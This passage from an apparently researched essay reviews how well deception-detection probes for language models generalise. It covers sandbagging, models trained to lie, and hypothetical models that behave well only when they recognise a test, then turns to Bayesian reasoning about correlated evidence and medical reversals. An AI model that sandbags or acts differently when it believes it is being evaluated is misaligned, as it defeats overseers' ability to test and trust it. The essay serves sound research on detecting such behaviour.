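Goyal and colleagues trained probes on lies that a prompt had requested, then tested them on lies that arose in other ways. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested transfer to two questions about insider trading and to sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared probes across several kinds of truth and dishonesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had models play characters such as a flat-earther, then put true and false answers after the same character prompt so that the prompt no longer predicted the label. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared lies induced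 by prompts with lies instilled by training.

| Evaluation | Familiar setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.67 on average |
| *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* | 0.936, 0.950, 0.869 (trained on the target data) | 0.874, 0.706, 0.606 (trained elsewhere) |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Above 0.95 | About 0.28 in one case |
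| Von Klinski and colleagues, one earlier probe | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Cooney and colleagues, three detectors | 0.81–0.85 | 0.50–0.65 |

The last row gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers. The other rows give AUROC. On both scales, 0.5 is chance. A score of 0.28 is worse than chance because the probe ranks truth and falsehood the wrong way round.

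The information was usually still there. Probes trained on the target data did well in the second row, and the *Truthfulness Spectrum* study found that training on all its domains together gave high scores on each one. The original probes had learned a direction that correlated with lying in one dataset but not in the next.

Von Klinski and colleagues identified one such confounder. They wrote arithmetic questions in which the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. Almost all the earlier probes scored below chance, which suggests that they were partly tracking whether the model was following instructions. A new probe, trained on extra examples where the instructions required a false answer, scored 0.976 on the character test. But on Gemma 4, one earlier probe scored only 0.171 on the character test despite passing all three of the researchers' tests for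 such confounders almost perfectly, so there was evidently another confounder they hadn't found.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't solve this and can make it worse. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, performance on new kinds of lie held steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined, while performance on the familiar kind kept rising. A team that chose between probes by their scores on the familiar kind would have picked one that did worse on new kinds.

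Published detection rates also need checking. Cooney and colleagues found a coding error behind a 2025 result in which a probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. After correction, the probe caught 73.2%. They conclude that detectors may still help as one tool among many, but cannot support 95% confidence in a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G."

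These results give considerable support to the view that claims should be judged by prediction on cases with known answers. The probes were highly accurate on unseen examples, sometimes from several models, but the problem became apparent only when the setting changed.

### States that nobody can label

Testing predictions against known answers is difficult for the most important claims, because they are about states for which nobody has those answers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that no examples of strategic deception are labelled confidently enough to test a detector on. A model trained to misbehave at a trigger phrase may be responding automatically. A model told to play a dishonest agent may be writing fiction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown prompts from a popular honesty test, often guessed that an AI researcher had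 written them. A prompt may also change what the model takes to be true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, so its false statements about itself might not be lies.

Researchers who train a state into a model still have to show that the training worked. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The team also built 13 models whose written reasoning did reveal the hidden belief. But as they acknowledge, verifying a belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases with lies that are detectable in some way.

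Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) also give direct evidence, in *Would this change your answer?*, that success on planted cases doesn't carry over. They collected odd behaviours that models showed without special training and tested their causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A second AI had to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Three tools for reading activations had all helped in auditing games, but they didn't improve its predictions over reading the transcript.

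Karvonen and colleagues suggest this may be because a planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a topic that is absent from the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already. The tools' output tended to include both the cause and the behaviour, but for one tool the study examined, it explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The tools therefore mostly provided evidence of co-occurrence, while the claim being tested was causal. The study excluded steering and patching because they come close to running the experiment itself, so its results aren't evidence against interventions.

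Karvonen and colleagues themselves raise the objection that researchers need interpretability most where nothing else can check the answer, so any test with known answers will be a stand-in. The test should therefore resemble the real question as closely as possible. A tool that fails it is unlikely to do better on harder cases, while success is a reason to trust the tool somewhat more. The DeepMind team likewise warns that a lie detector can excel on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and tells researchers to keep looking for ways a tool could succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal.

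This seems right, but it makes known-answer tests much more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. Rejecting a method that fails takes little further argument, but a success supports a claim about an unlabelled state only if that state resembles the tested cases in the respects that matter. Evidence of that resemblance has to come from outside the test, such as from an account of the mechanism.

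The developer could still learn a lot from such a test. It could train some small models to behave well only when they recognise a test, and others to behave well only when the stakes are high, then have the team analyse them without knowing which is which. Suppose the team reports "test recognition" for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. For a model equally likely to belong to either group, that report should raise confidence in test recognition from 50% to only about 56%. The 90% and 70% are invented, but the team could measure its actual rates before anyone relied on its claim about the real model.

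## Does agreement among weak lines of evidence add up?

A known-answer test can measure how often one method goes wrong, but the developer's team has four lines of evidence for its claim about the direction for "I am being tested", and all four agree. How much this agreement should raise the team's confidence depends on whether all four could be wrong for the same reason. Simple probability shows that this can make a very large difference.

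### Four lines that fail separately

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update their confidence in the claim, researchers convert that confidence from a probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), and multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the team starts with a confidence of 0.1 in its claim, or odds of 1 to 9. Each line has a 0.8 probability of coming out positive if the claim is true and a 0.4 probability if it is false. These figures and the others in this example are illustrative. One positive line has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, which raises confidence only to 0.18. Four positive lines have a ratio of

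(0.8 / 0.4)⁴ = 16.

Four weak results raise the odds of an initially unlikely claim to 16 to 9, which is a confidence of 16/25 = 0.64.

This multiplication is valid only under a condition that Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call conditional probabilistic independence. For results E₁ and E₂ and a claim H, it requires

P(E₁ and E₂∣H) = P(E₁∣H) × P(E₂∣H),

and the same equation with "H is false" in place of H. In other words, if someone already knew whether the claim was true, learning one result would tell her nothing more about the other.

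### A fault that all four lines share

Now suppose there is a 0.2 probability of a fault that makes every line positive whatever the truth. In the developer's case, the fault could be that the test prompts all have higher stakes than the ordinary ones. If n lines are positive, the ratio becomes

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4ⁿ).

The first 0.2 on each side is the chance that the fault produces the agreement. The rest is the chance that there is no fault and the lines agree anyway.

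| Positive lines | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.520 | 1.62 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 0.712 | 0.328 | 2.17 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.610 | 0.251 | 2.43 | 0.212 |
| 4 | 0.528 | 0.220 | 2.39 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 0.462 | 0.208 | 2.22 | 0.198 |
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.200 | 1.43 | 0.137 |

Four agreeing lines now raise confidence to only 0.21, compared with 0.64 before. The ratio peaks at three lines and then declines, so the fourth positive result slightly lowers the team's confidence. This is because the fault guarantees a positive result, while without the fault a true claim produces one only 80% of the time. After four positive results, the probability of a fault has risen from 0.2 to about 0.8.

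Stronger tests of the same kind wouldn't help much. The numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't fall below 0.2, so the ratio can't exceed 5, no matter how many lines agree or how accurate each one is when the fault is absent. To raise its confidence from 0.1 to 0.95, the team would need a ratio of 171, which is possible only if the probability of such a fault is below about 0.6%.

Much rarer faults can produce the same effect. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) applied this reasoning to police line-ups. They used an experiment in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time when he was present. They assumed that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time, and that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, confidence in his guilt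 peaks below 95% with three unanimous witnesses, then falls as more agree. If only one line-up in 10,000 is this badly run, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten who agree provide less evidence than three.

These results depend on how the tests behave when the fault is present. Gunn and colleagues point out that if a faulty test still responds slightly to the truth, confidence will fall at first and then rise again as results accumulate. They also treat a line-up as either fair or badly biased, though real faults vary in severity. They acknowledge that the results depend heavily on how common biases of different sizes are, so the developer can't count on confidence starting to fall at exactly the third line. The upper limit on the ratio is a safer lesson from the example, because it requires only some chance that a single fault could produce all the agreement.

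### Replacing one line

The team can do much better by changing one of its four lines than by adding a fifth. Suppose it replaces one with a comparison in which the tests and the ordinary requests have equal stakes, so the fault cannot affect the result. If all four lines are positive, the ratio is

(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8⁴) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4⁴) = 0.488 / 0.100 ≈ 4.9,

and confidence rises to 0.35. This is the ratio for three lines that share the fault, 2.43, multiplied by 2 for the separate one.

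Alternatively, the team could reverse the stakes, using trivial tests and weighty ordinary requests. Suppose the fault would then make this line negative whatever the truth. Four positive results can now occur only if the fault is absent, so the ratio is

(0.8 × 0.8⁴) / (0.8 × 0.4⁴) = 16,

and confidence returns to 0.64. This puts a number on the epidemiologists' preference for biases that run in opposite directions.

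Of course, the team can't count on getting a positive result. If the other three lines are positive and the reversed one is negative, the ratio is

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8³ × 0.2) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4³ × 0.6) = 0.282 / 0.231 ≈ 1.2,

which leaves confidence at 0.12. The reversed test is valuable because it could remove nearly all the support that the other three lines seem to provide.

Statisticians have formalized the idea of separate lines of evidence. In *The General Structure of Evidence Factors in Observational Studies*, Rosenbaum (2017) defines a study as having two evidence factors if it allows two nearly independent tests of the hypothesis that a treatment has no effect, and certain biases that would invalidate one test do not affect the other. A separate sensitivity analysis for each test estimates how large a bias would have to be to explain the result.

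Both factors can come from the same data. Researchers could compare smokers to non-smokers, and then compare smokers with more of a nicotine by-product in their blood to smokers with less. If people who take up smoking differ from other people in some important way, this could distort the first comparison without affecting the second. The developer's team could similarly compare tests to ordinary requests, and then compare obvious tests to disguised ones at the same level of stakes. Some biases might still affect both comparisons, so two evidence factors protect only against biases that affect one and not the other.

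### Whether more varied evidence is always better

The calculations so far support what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. But Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions to it. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or a randomiser that gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth. A scientist who has one positive report can get a second from the same instrument or from a new one. A positive report from the new instrument is worth more only if

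1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0.

If r and a are both 0.2, the inequality fails. When the instrument tests the hypothesis directly, two positive reports from the same instrument have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, compared with 5.06 for one positive report from each of two instruments. A randomiser that rarely gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so the second positive report suggests that the instrument works.

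Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that this treats an unreliable instrument as random, when it could be systematically biased. With biased instruments, two fully independent sources always give stronger support than one shared source. When sources are partly independent, some exceptions remain, but only if each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Systematic bias also fits interpretability better, since prompts that confound tests with stakes will do so every time someone uses them.

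In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier showed that the thesis can fail even when the sources are probably reliable. In one of their examples, a hypothesis starts at 0.50, and a source has a 75% chance of being reliable and about an 8% chance of being biased towards positive reports. The source tests for consequences that each occur 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. After one positive report, confidence in the hypothesis rises to 0.79. If the source then reports a second, different consequence, confidence falls to 0.67. Each consequence is fairly unlikely even if the hypothesis is true, so the two positive reports suggest bias, the probability of which rises to 67%. A second report of the first consequence would have left confidence at 0.79.

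The team's situation resembles this example because its probe and ablation test different consequences of the claim but rely on the same prompts and direction, so in effect they share a source. The example is a weaker objection to triangulation, since in the same model, replacing a fully shared source with two fully independent ones always strengthens the evidence. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. Making the tested consequences slightly more diverse failed to strengthen the evidence in about 28% of the combinations of settings they examined, though this figure isn't the chance of meeting such a case in practice. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, add that the value of consistent results depends on how one models unreliability.

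Scientists often judge methods to be independent if they use different equipment or theories. Stegenga and Menon argue that this isn't enough, and that it is easy to overlook something the methods share. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, after seeing it with both electron and light microscopes and with several ways of preserving the cells. Most scientists now think it was an artefact. The studies shared a technique for preparing the samples.

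However, a shared weakness doesn't make a claim false. In 1944, Oswald Avery and his colleagues presented six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn one type of bacterium into another. Critics pointed out that all six used the same purified material, and that chemical tests of the time could have missed up to 5% protein in it. The critics were right that the evidence depended on the purification, but Avery's conclusion was basically correct.

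Even results with no shared fault can mislead when combined. In an example from Stegenga and Menon, half the suspects in a murder are from La Jolla, California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Each trait occurs in 60% of the suspects from La Jolla and 40% of the others, so each has a ratio of 1.5 in favour of La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together have a ratio of 0.5, which counts against La Jolla. The example is contrived, as Stegenga and Menon acknowledge, but it shows that a team can know the ratio for each line of evidence without knowing the ratio for all of them combined.

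### What to do when lines disagree

So far the lines have mostly agreed, but Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, argues that lines of evidence usually don't. In his example, clinicians believed that influenza spread by close contact, because outbreaks seldom covered long distances and staff rarely caught it without providing close care. Other scientists cited mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane as evidence that it could travel through the air. Officials had to choose masks for health workers, and British guidance appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how the evidence was weighed.

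Stegenga distinguishes inconsistency, where results contradict each other, from incongruity, where they are too different in kind to compare. Incongruity is common in interpretability. For example, a probe's AUROC, a rise in misconduct after ablation and an analysis of the weights have no common unit. Stegenga concludes that in hard cases an appeal to several methods is "worse than useless", because having several methods created the problem.

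Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, replies that agreement across methods still has an important role as an aim that scientists can work towards, even if they haven't reached it yet. The debate also concerns whether theorems about voting show that evidence cannot be combined. Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, argues that combining evidence differs in important ways from combining people's preferences, and that such a theorem draws attention to irrelevant issues.

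The worked example supports a limited reply to Stegenga. Return to the four original lines, all of which the fault would turn positive. If three are positive and one is negative, the fault must be absent, and the ratio is

(0.8³ × 0.2) / (0.4³ × 0.6) ≈ 2.7.

Confidence is then 0.23, slightly above the 0.21 for four positive lines. Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law, which required acquittal when all 23 judges on a court voted for a death sentence. Disagreement is useful evidence in such cases, but only if someone can say how each line would behave if the fault were present. Otherwise, Stegenga's complaint is still a good one.

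Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, defend combining methods even when researchers don't know which to trust. They start from W. E. B. Du Bois's study of Black households in Philadelphia in the 1890s. Du Bois estimated each household's income by four methods, including asking the family and looking at the home, and relied on estimates that at least three of the methods supported.

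Heesen and colleagues treat methods as voters. Suppose three methods choose among four income brackets, and each independently has a 1/3 chance of choosing the right one and a 2/9 chance of choosing each wrong one. The most popular answer, with ties broken at random, is right with probability 29/81, or about 36%. That is only slightly better than one method's 33%, but the advantage grows as methods are added. Even if one method is perfect and the other two guess at random, voting is right 9 times in 16, compared with 8 in 16 for a researcher who picks a method at random. The argument also applies when methods disagree, so it partly answers Stegenga.

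Trpin's *Against methodological gambling* objects to breaking ties at random. With one perfect method, two guessing methods and three possible answers, voting is right with probability 17/27, while picking a method at random is right with probability 15/27. If lucky guesses in ties are not counted, voting also falls to 15/27. Trpin recommends withholding judgement when there is no clear winner, and argues that this has a higher expected value. The developer can follow this advice by delaying the release, though delay has drawbacks too.

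The voting model assumes that methods err independently, which is the more serious limit for interpretability. Heesen and colleagues leave correlated errors for future work. Suppose the two guessing methods always make the same guess among the four brackets. They will outvote the perfect method whenever they are wrong, so voting will be right only 1 time in 4, while picking one method at random would still be right half the time. Voting is sensible when we don't know which method is good, but it can do worse than a random pick when several bad methods share a fault.

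### Selective reporting as a shared fault

Selective reporting can give several lines of evidence the same fault, even if each experiment was done correctly. If a team runs many tests and reports only those that support its claim, all the reported evidence will favor the claim whether or not it is true.

Suppose the team runs ten independent tests with the same rates as before, and reports four positive results. If the claim is true, the probability of getting at least four positives is 0.999. If it is false, the probability is still 0.618. A reader who knows the team's policy but not the full results should therefore use a ratio of

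0.999 / 0.618 ≈ 1.6,

which raises confidence only to 0.15. A reader who thinks that the team ran just four tests will use a ratio of 16. If the team discloses that the other six tests were negative, each of those has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3, and the total is

2⁴ × (1/3)⁶ ≈ 0.02.

Confidence then falls to about 0.002. The four positive results are the same in each case, but the full record is strong evidence against the claim.

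Choosing varied methods does not protect against this. Even the test with reversed stakes would be useless, because the reader would never see a negative result from it. Interpretability teams have many opportunities for such selection, since they can try different layers, prompts and output measures, and may not think of each combination as a separate test.

Medicine has the same problem. *A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence* (2018) compares published observational research to a huge fishing expedition, because journals mainly report significant results and readers cannot correct for tests they never see. It proposes running a large set of comparisons, such as between depression treatments, and publishing all the results. The developer's team could do the same by recording every test it runs and including the full record in its report.

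Tests that nobody ran can also be informative. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) models research in which scientists can produce both weak and strong results. In this model, more weak results in favour of a hypothesis can make it less probable, because they suggest that many scientists are interested in the question, and some should then have found strong results if the hypothesis were true. A reader of the team's report might wonder why it contains four suggestive experiments but not the easy one that would separate tests from stakes.

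### Finding out whether two methods fail independently

Researchers can test whether a probe and an ablation fail independently by running both on a set of models for which they know a claim is false. Suppose each method wrongly supports the claim in 40 of 100 such models. If the methods fail independently, both should be wrong in about 16 models, and chance would seldom take that number outside the range from 11 to 21. If both were wrong in 36, they would clearly share a fault, and two positive results could be weaker evidence than one. For example, if each method detects 80% of true claims and their misses are independent, the likelihood ratio for two positives is 0.64 / 0.36 ≈ 1.8, compared with 2 for a single positive.

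The *AuditBench* models could supply some of these cases, since a claim like "this model secretly favours Russia's interests" is false for most of them. Researchers would also need models for which the claim is true, because the lines of evidence have to be independent among those models too.

Comparing lines of evidence two at a time can miss a damaging fault. In the worked example, each line is positive in 52% of false cases once the fault is included. Two independent lines with that error rate would both be positive in about 27 of 100 models. The fault raises this only to 33, an increase that is hard to distinguish from chance. Yet the fault cuts the ratio for four lines from 16 to 2.4. Researchers can detect it much more easily by counting how often all four lines are wrong together, which would be in about 22 models instead of 7.

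Heesen and colleagues suggest counting two methods as one if they almost always give the same answer. But two very accurate methods would also almost always agree, so agreement on wrong answers is better evidence of a shared fault.

These counts can reveal only faults that occur in the chosen models, so researchers should also introduce the fault they suspect. The developer's team could again use the small models trained to behave well only when the stakes are high, this time with prompts in which tests always have high stakes. If the probe and the ablation both wrongly indicate that the models recognise tests, and both stop doing so when the team gives tests and non-tests equal stakes, they share that fault. If only the probe's result changes, the ablation does not depend on the same confusion.

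The two methods also need separate starting points. Stegenga reports a similar concern from the philosopher William Bechtel, who argued that scientists often calibrate new techniques against existing ones, so their agreement isn't independent. If the team ablates the direction that its probe found, any error in choosing that direction will affect both results. A second group could look for components that affect the model's behavior, using different prompts and without seeing the probe's direction. If it found nearly the same direction, the team would have much better reason to count the two results as separate evidence.

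## Medical cases where agreeing evidence was wrong

Doctors have several times prescribed a treatment because different kinds of evidence agreed that it worked, but large randomised trials later contradicted that evidence. After the trials, researchers could work out what had gone wrong with the earlier evidence.

*Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* cites systematic reviews in which observational studies and trials generally agreed, so such reversals aren't the rule. But the agreement was often loose. In one comparison, odds ratios from the two kinds of study differed by more than 50% in 62% of cases.

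### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In the 1990s, good evidence seemed to show that hormone therapy after menopause protected women from heart disease. A 1991 meta-analysis of observational studies found that it halved the risk (relative risk 0.50, 95% interval 0.43 to 0.56). *Data dredging, bias, or confounding* (Davey Smith and Ebrahim, 2002) quotes the meta-analysis's conclusion that confounding was unlikely to explain the result.

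Biological evidence also suggested that oestrogen protects against heart disease. Women tend to develop heart disease several years later than men, and their risk rises around the age when oestrogen declines. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* reports experiments in which oestrogen widened blood vessels and reduced scarring in the heart. *Coronary Artery Disease in Women* describes a randomised trial, PEPI, in which oestrogen improved women's cholesterol.

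Trials that counted heart attacks had different results. In HERS, a trial in women who already had heart disease, coronary events rose among hormone users in the first two years and fell in the next two, with no net benefit. The Women's Health Initiative then tested oestrogen plus progestin in 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 (*Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women*, 2002). Its monitoring board recommended stopping after 5.2 years of a planned 8.5 because the overall risks exceeded the benefits. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.24, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.54. This leaves some doubt about whether the treatment caused heart disease, but it rules out a halving of risk for the women in the trial.

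The observational studies probably shared a bias. Davey Smith and Ebrahim point out that women who used hormones may have been less likely to smoke or be poor and more likely to exercise. The meta-analysis could not remove this difference. Diana Petitti and her colleagues had already noted in 1986 that hormone users also seemed to be protected from accidental and violent deaths, by about as much as from heart disease. Oestrogen is unlikely to prevent accidents, so these deaths served as a negative control, and the apparent protection against them suggested that the observational studies were biased.

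The cholesterol result had a different problem. PEPI was randomised, so healthier habits could not explain its finding, which was correct. But the finding was about cholesterol, and only the observational studies had estimated the effect on heart disease. The evidence therefore did not meet Lawlor and colleagues' requirement that the approaches being compared address the same causal question.

### The dispute over timing

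Researchers still disagree about why the observational studies and the trials differed. *Point*, an essay on how studies recruit people, attributes the difference to the choice of participants. The observational studies started with women who were already taking hormones, most of whom had passed the early period of raised risk. When researchers divided the Women's Health Initiative's observational data by how long women had used hormones, the results were consistent with those of its trial.

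Another possibility is that the observational studies and the trials were both roughly right, but about different women. Women in the trials had typically started hormones longer after menopause than women in the observational studies. The timing hypothesis is that oestrogen protects arteries that are still healthy and harms those that are already diseased. The table gives the risk on hormones divided by the risk on placebo in the Women's Health Initiative trials.

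| Treatment and grouping | Youngest | Middle | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen plus progestin, by years since menopause (under 10, 10–19, 20 or more) | 0.89 | 1.22 | 1.71 |
| Oestrogen alone, by age (50–59, 60–69, 70–79) | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| Oestrogen alone in women with hot flushes, by age (50–59, 60–69, 70–79) | 0.85 | 1.31 | Substantially raised |

The figures for all women cover coronary disease and come from *Advances in hormone replacement therapy*. The figures for women with hot flushes cover cardiovascular disease generally and come from a reanalysis, *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Diseases in Women With Vasomotor Symptoms* (2025). Shaughnessy summarises the reanalysis, and I.M. Matters (2025) summarises its results for the oldest group.

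The pattern is suggestive, but each group is small. For women in their fifties with hot flushes, the interval runs from 0.53 to 1.35, which allows for either a large benefit or appreciable harm. Two later trials tested the hypothesis directly, and *Menopause and vascular endothelial health* reports that their results, which were about artery disease rather than heart attacks, disagreed. In ELITE, hormones slowed artery disease in women who started early, while KEEPS found no effect on the thickness of artery walls.

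In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration began removing heart disease from the boxed warnings on hormone-based menopause drugs, according to a later FDA announcement. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reports that some doctors welcomed the change and others thought the process was flawed. The HHS fact sheet *FDA Initiates Removal of “Black Box” Warnings from Menopausal Hormone Replacement Therapy* mentions an association with a 50% lower risk of heart attack, the same size as the 1991 estimate.

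A cohort study published in September 2026 found a 22% lower risk of cardiovascular events in women who started hormone therapy early, according to VCU Health. The women chose whether to take hormones, so the study is open to the same doubts as the older ones. HealthDay's *Hormone therapy for menopause might have heart health benefits* (2026) reports that the researchers advised against taking hormones solely to protect the heart.

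The claim that hormone therapy protects postmenopausal women in general from heart disease was wrong. For women in their fifties, the therapy probably does not raise the risk and may lower it. The trials showed that the earlier evidence had misled doctors about the women in the trials, but they didn't show whether the main fault was confounding, recruitment or a difference in who was treated.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

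A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and leaves patients with extra beats. These beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the resulting inference that suppressing the extra beats should prevent sudden deaths. Drugs such as flecainide did suppress the extra beats.

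The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. It enrolled 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, and gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and the rest a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial after an average of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and died from irregular heartbeats at 3.6 times the rate (1.7 to 7.9).

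A second trial tested another drug of this kind and also ended early, in 1992, with more deaths among treated patients. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the drugs did suppress the extra beats. Safety data from before CAST had linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in patients with heart disease.

The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about. A doctor choosing a drug needs to know whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome, which is an association across treatments. A surrogate can seem trustworthy because people with worse readings have worse outcomes, but this is an association across people.

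A simple equation separates the two. Suppose a drug changes the number of extra beats by ΔS and the risk of death by

ΔY = βΔS + γ,

where β is the effect of each extra beat on the risk of death and γ is the drug's effect by every other route. Researchers who compare untreated people can at best estimate β, and only if they have dealt with common causes such as damaged heart muscle. They learn nothing about γ, because nobody in their data is taking the drug. In CAST, ΔS was negative and ΔY was positive, so γ must have been harmful enough to outweigh any benefit from suppressing the beats. The result doesn't settle whether β was zero.

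Surrogates are the medical counterpart of co-perturbation. Before CAST, doctors had seen the drugs change the marker but had not measured their effect on deaths, so they had only half of a co-perturbation result. Even a full result from one drug would not have separated β from γ.

Researchers can learn more from many treatments that change the marker by different amounts. LDL cholesterol has this kind of support. *Non-linear Mendelian randomization* (Hamilton, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 26 trials in which each 1 mmol/l reduction in LDL cholesterol lowered the odds of major vascular events by about 22%. But most of the trials used statins, so they are a better guide to other statins than to a drug that works differently. Hormone therapy also improved cholesterol, but its trials found no protection.

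Davey Smith, in *Triangulation and Mendelian randomization*, quotes a large 2009 analysis of observational data which suggested that treatments directed at HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol, might bring substantial further benefit. The review *Mendelian randomization* lists HDL among the apparently robust associations that trials did not confirm.

The developer's team has a similar problem when it rewrites safety tests to look like real work, because the rewriting may affect behavior by a route other than the direction. The team has tested only one intervention, which is like trying only one drug. It would have better evidence if it changed the activity along the direction in several unrelated ways and behavior changed in proportion each time.

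Philosophers, including Howick, often use CAST to argue that statistical evidence is better than reasoning from mechanisms. Bennett Holman disagrees because he thinks drug companies' financial interests distorted the evidence on a large scale. If he is right, CAST partly reflects a biased record and is weaker evidence against reasoning from mechanisms.

A trial that refutes a general claim may still tell us little about people unlike its participants. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence.

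### Antioxidant vitamins

Antioxidants neutralise reactive molecules that can damage cells, so it was plausible that people who consumed more of them would get less cancer and heart disease. In 1981, Richard Peto, Richard Doll and two colleagues asked in *Nature* whether dietary beta-carotene could reduce cancer rates, citing promising laboratory and observational findings. By 1990, Walter Willett, a leading nutrition researcher, thought the data strongly supported a protective effect of carotenoids against lung cancer. In 1994, a large randomised trial in male smokers found 18% more lung cancer among those taking beta-carotene (confidence interval 3% to 36%).

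Vitamin C allows a closer comparison. In an observational study, people whose blood level was 15.7 μmol/l higher had a lower risk of dying from coronary heart disease, with relative risks of 0.63 for women and 0.72 for men. Researchers then tested supplements that raised blood levels by the same amount in a trial of about 20,000 people at high risk. After five years, the relative risk was 1.06, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.16. *Observational versus randomised trial evidence* (2004), a reply to critics of this comparison, calls the two results contradictory and rightly says that the gap is too large for chance to explain. Five years of pills may have different effects from a lifetime of eating fruit, so the trial does not exclude every benefit of diet.

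Social confounding is the most likely explanation for the gap. A 2004 analysis by Lawlor and colleagues, included in Davey Smith's talk, related vitamin E levels in older women to childhood circumstances, social class, access to a car, smoking, exercise and leg length, which partly reflects childhood nutrition. A researcher who adjusts for smoking and current income will miss much of this and measure the rest with error.

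Such links are common. Davey Smith and Ebrahim calculated all 8,778 correlations between 133 measurements taken from more than 4,000 older women. About 88 should have been significant at the 1% level by chance, but more than 3,000 were. When over a third of all pairs are correlated, finding another correlation is poor evidence of a cause. A stricter significance threshold does not help, because the correlations are real. The antioxidant mechanism added little evidence, since Davey Smith and Ebrahim observe that researchers can usually find a plausible biological explanation for an association.

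### Vitamin D and a failure within triangulation

Mendelian randomisation should avoid social confounding, so it is a natural way to cross-check claims about vitamins. For vitamin D, it at first appeared to confirm the observational evidence, but later turned out not to.

*Estimating dose-response relationships for vitamin D with coronary heart disease* (2021) combined observational data on 500,962 people with genetic data on 386,406. In the observational data, people with low vitamin D had higher mortality. Genetically higher vitamin D made no difference to mortality in the population as a whole, which agreed with earlier trials. But among the roughly 4% of people who were deficient, a 10 nmol/l higher level was associated with 31% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.59 to 0.80).

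This was persuasive because it seemed to reconcile all the evidence. Most trials had recruited people regardless of their vitamin D level, so they could have missed a benefit limited to deficient people. A second genetic study, *Non-linear Mendelian randomization analyses support a role for vitamin D deficiency* (2022), also found that risk fell steeply as vitamin D rose from low levels. It used data from UK Biobank, which had supplied most of the genetic data for the 2021 study, so the two studies were far from independent.

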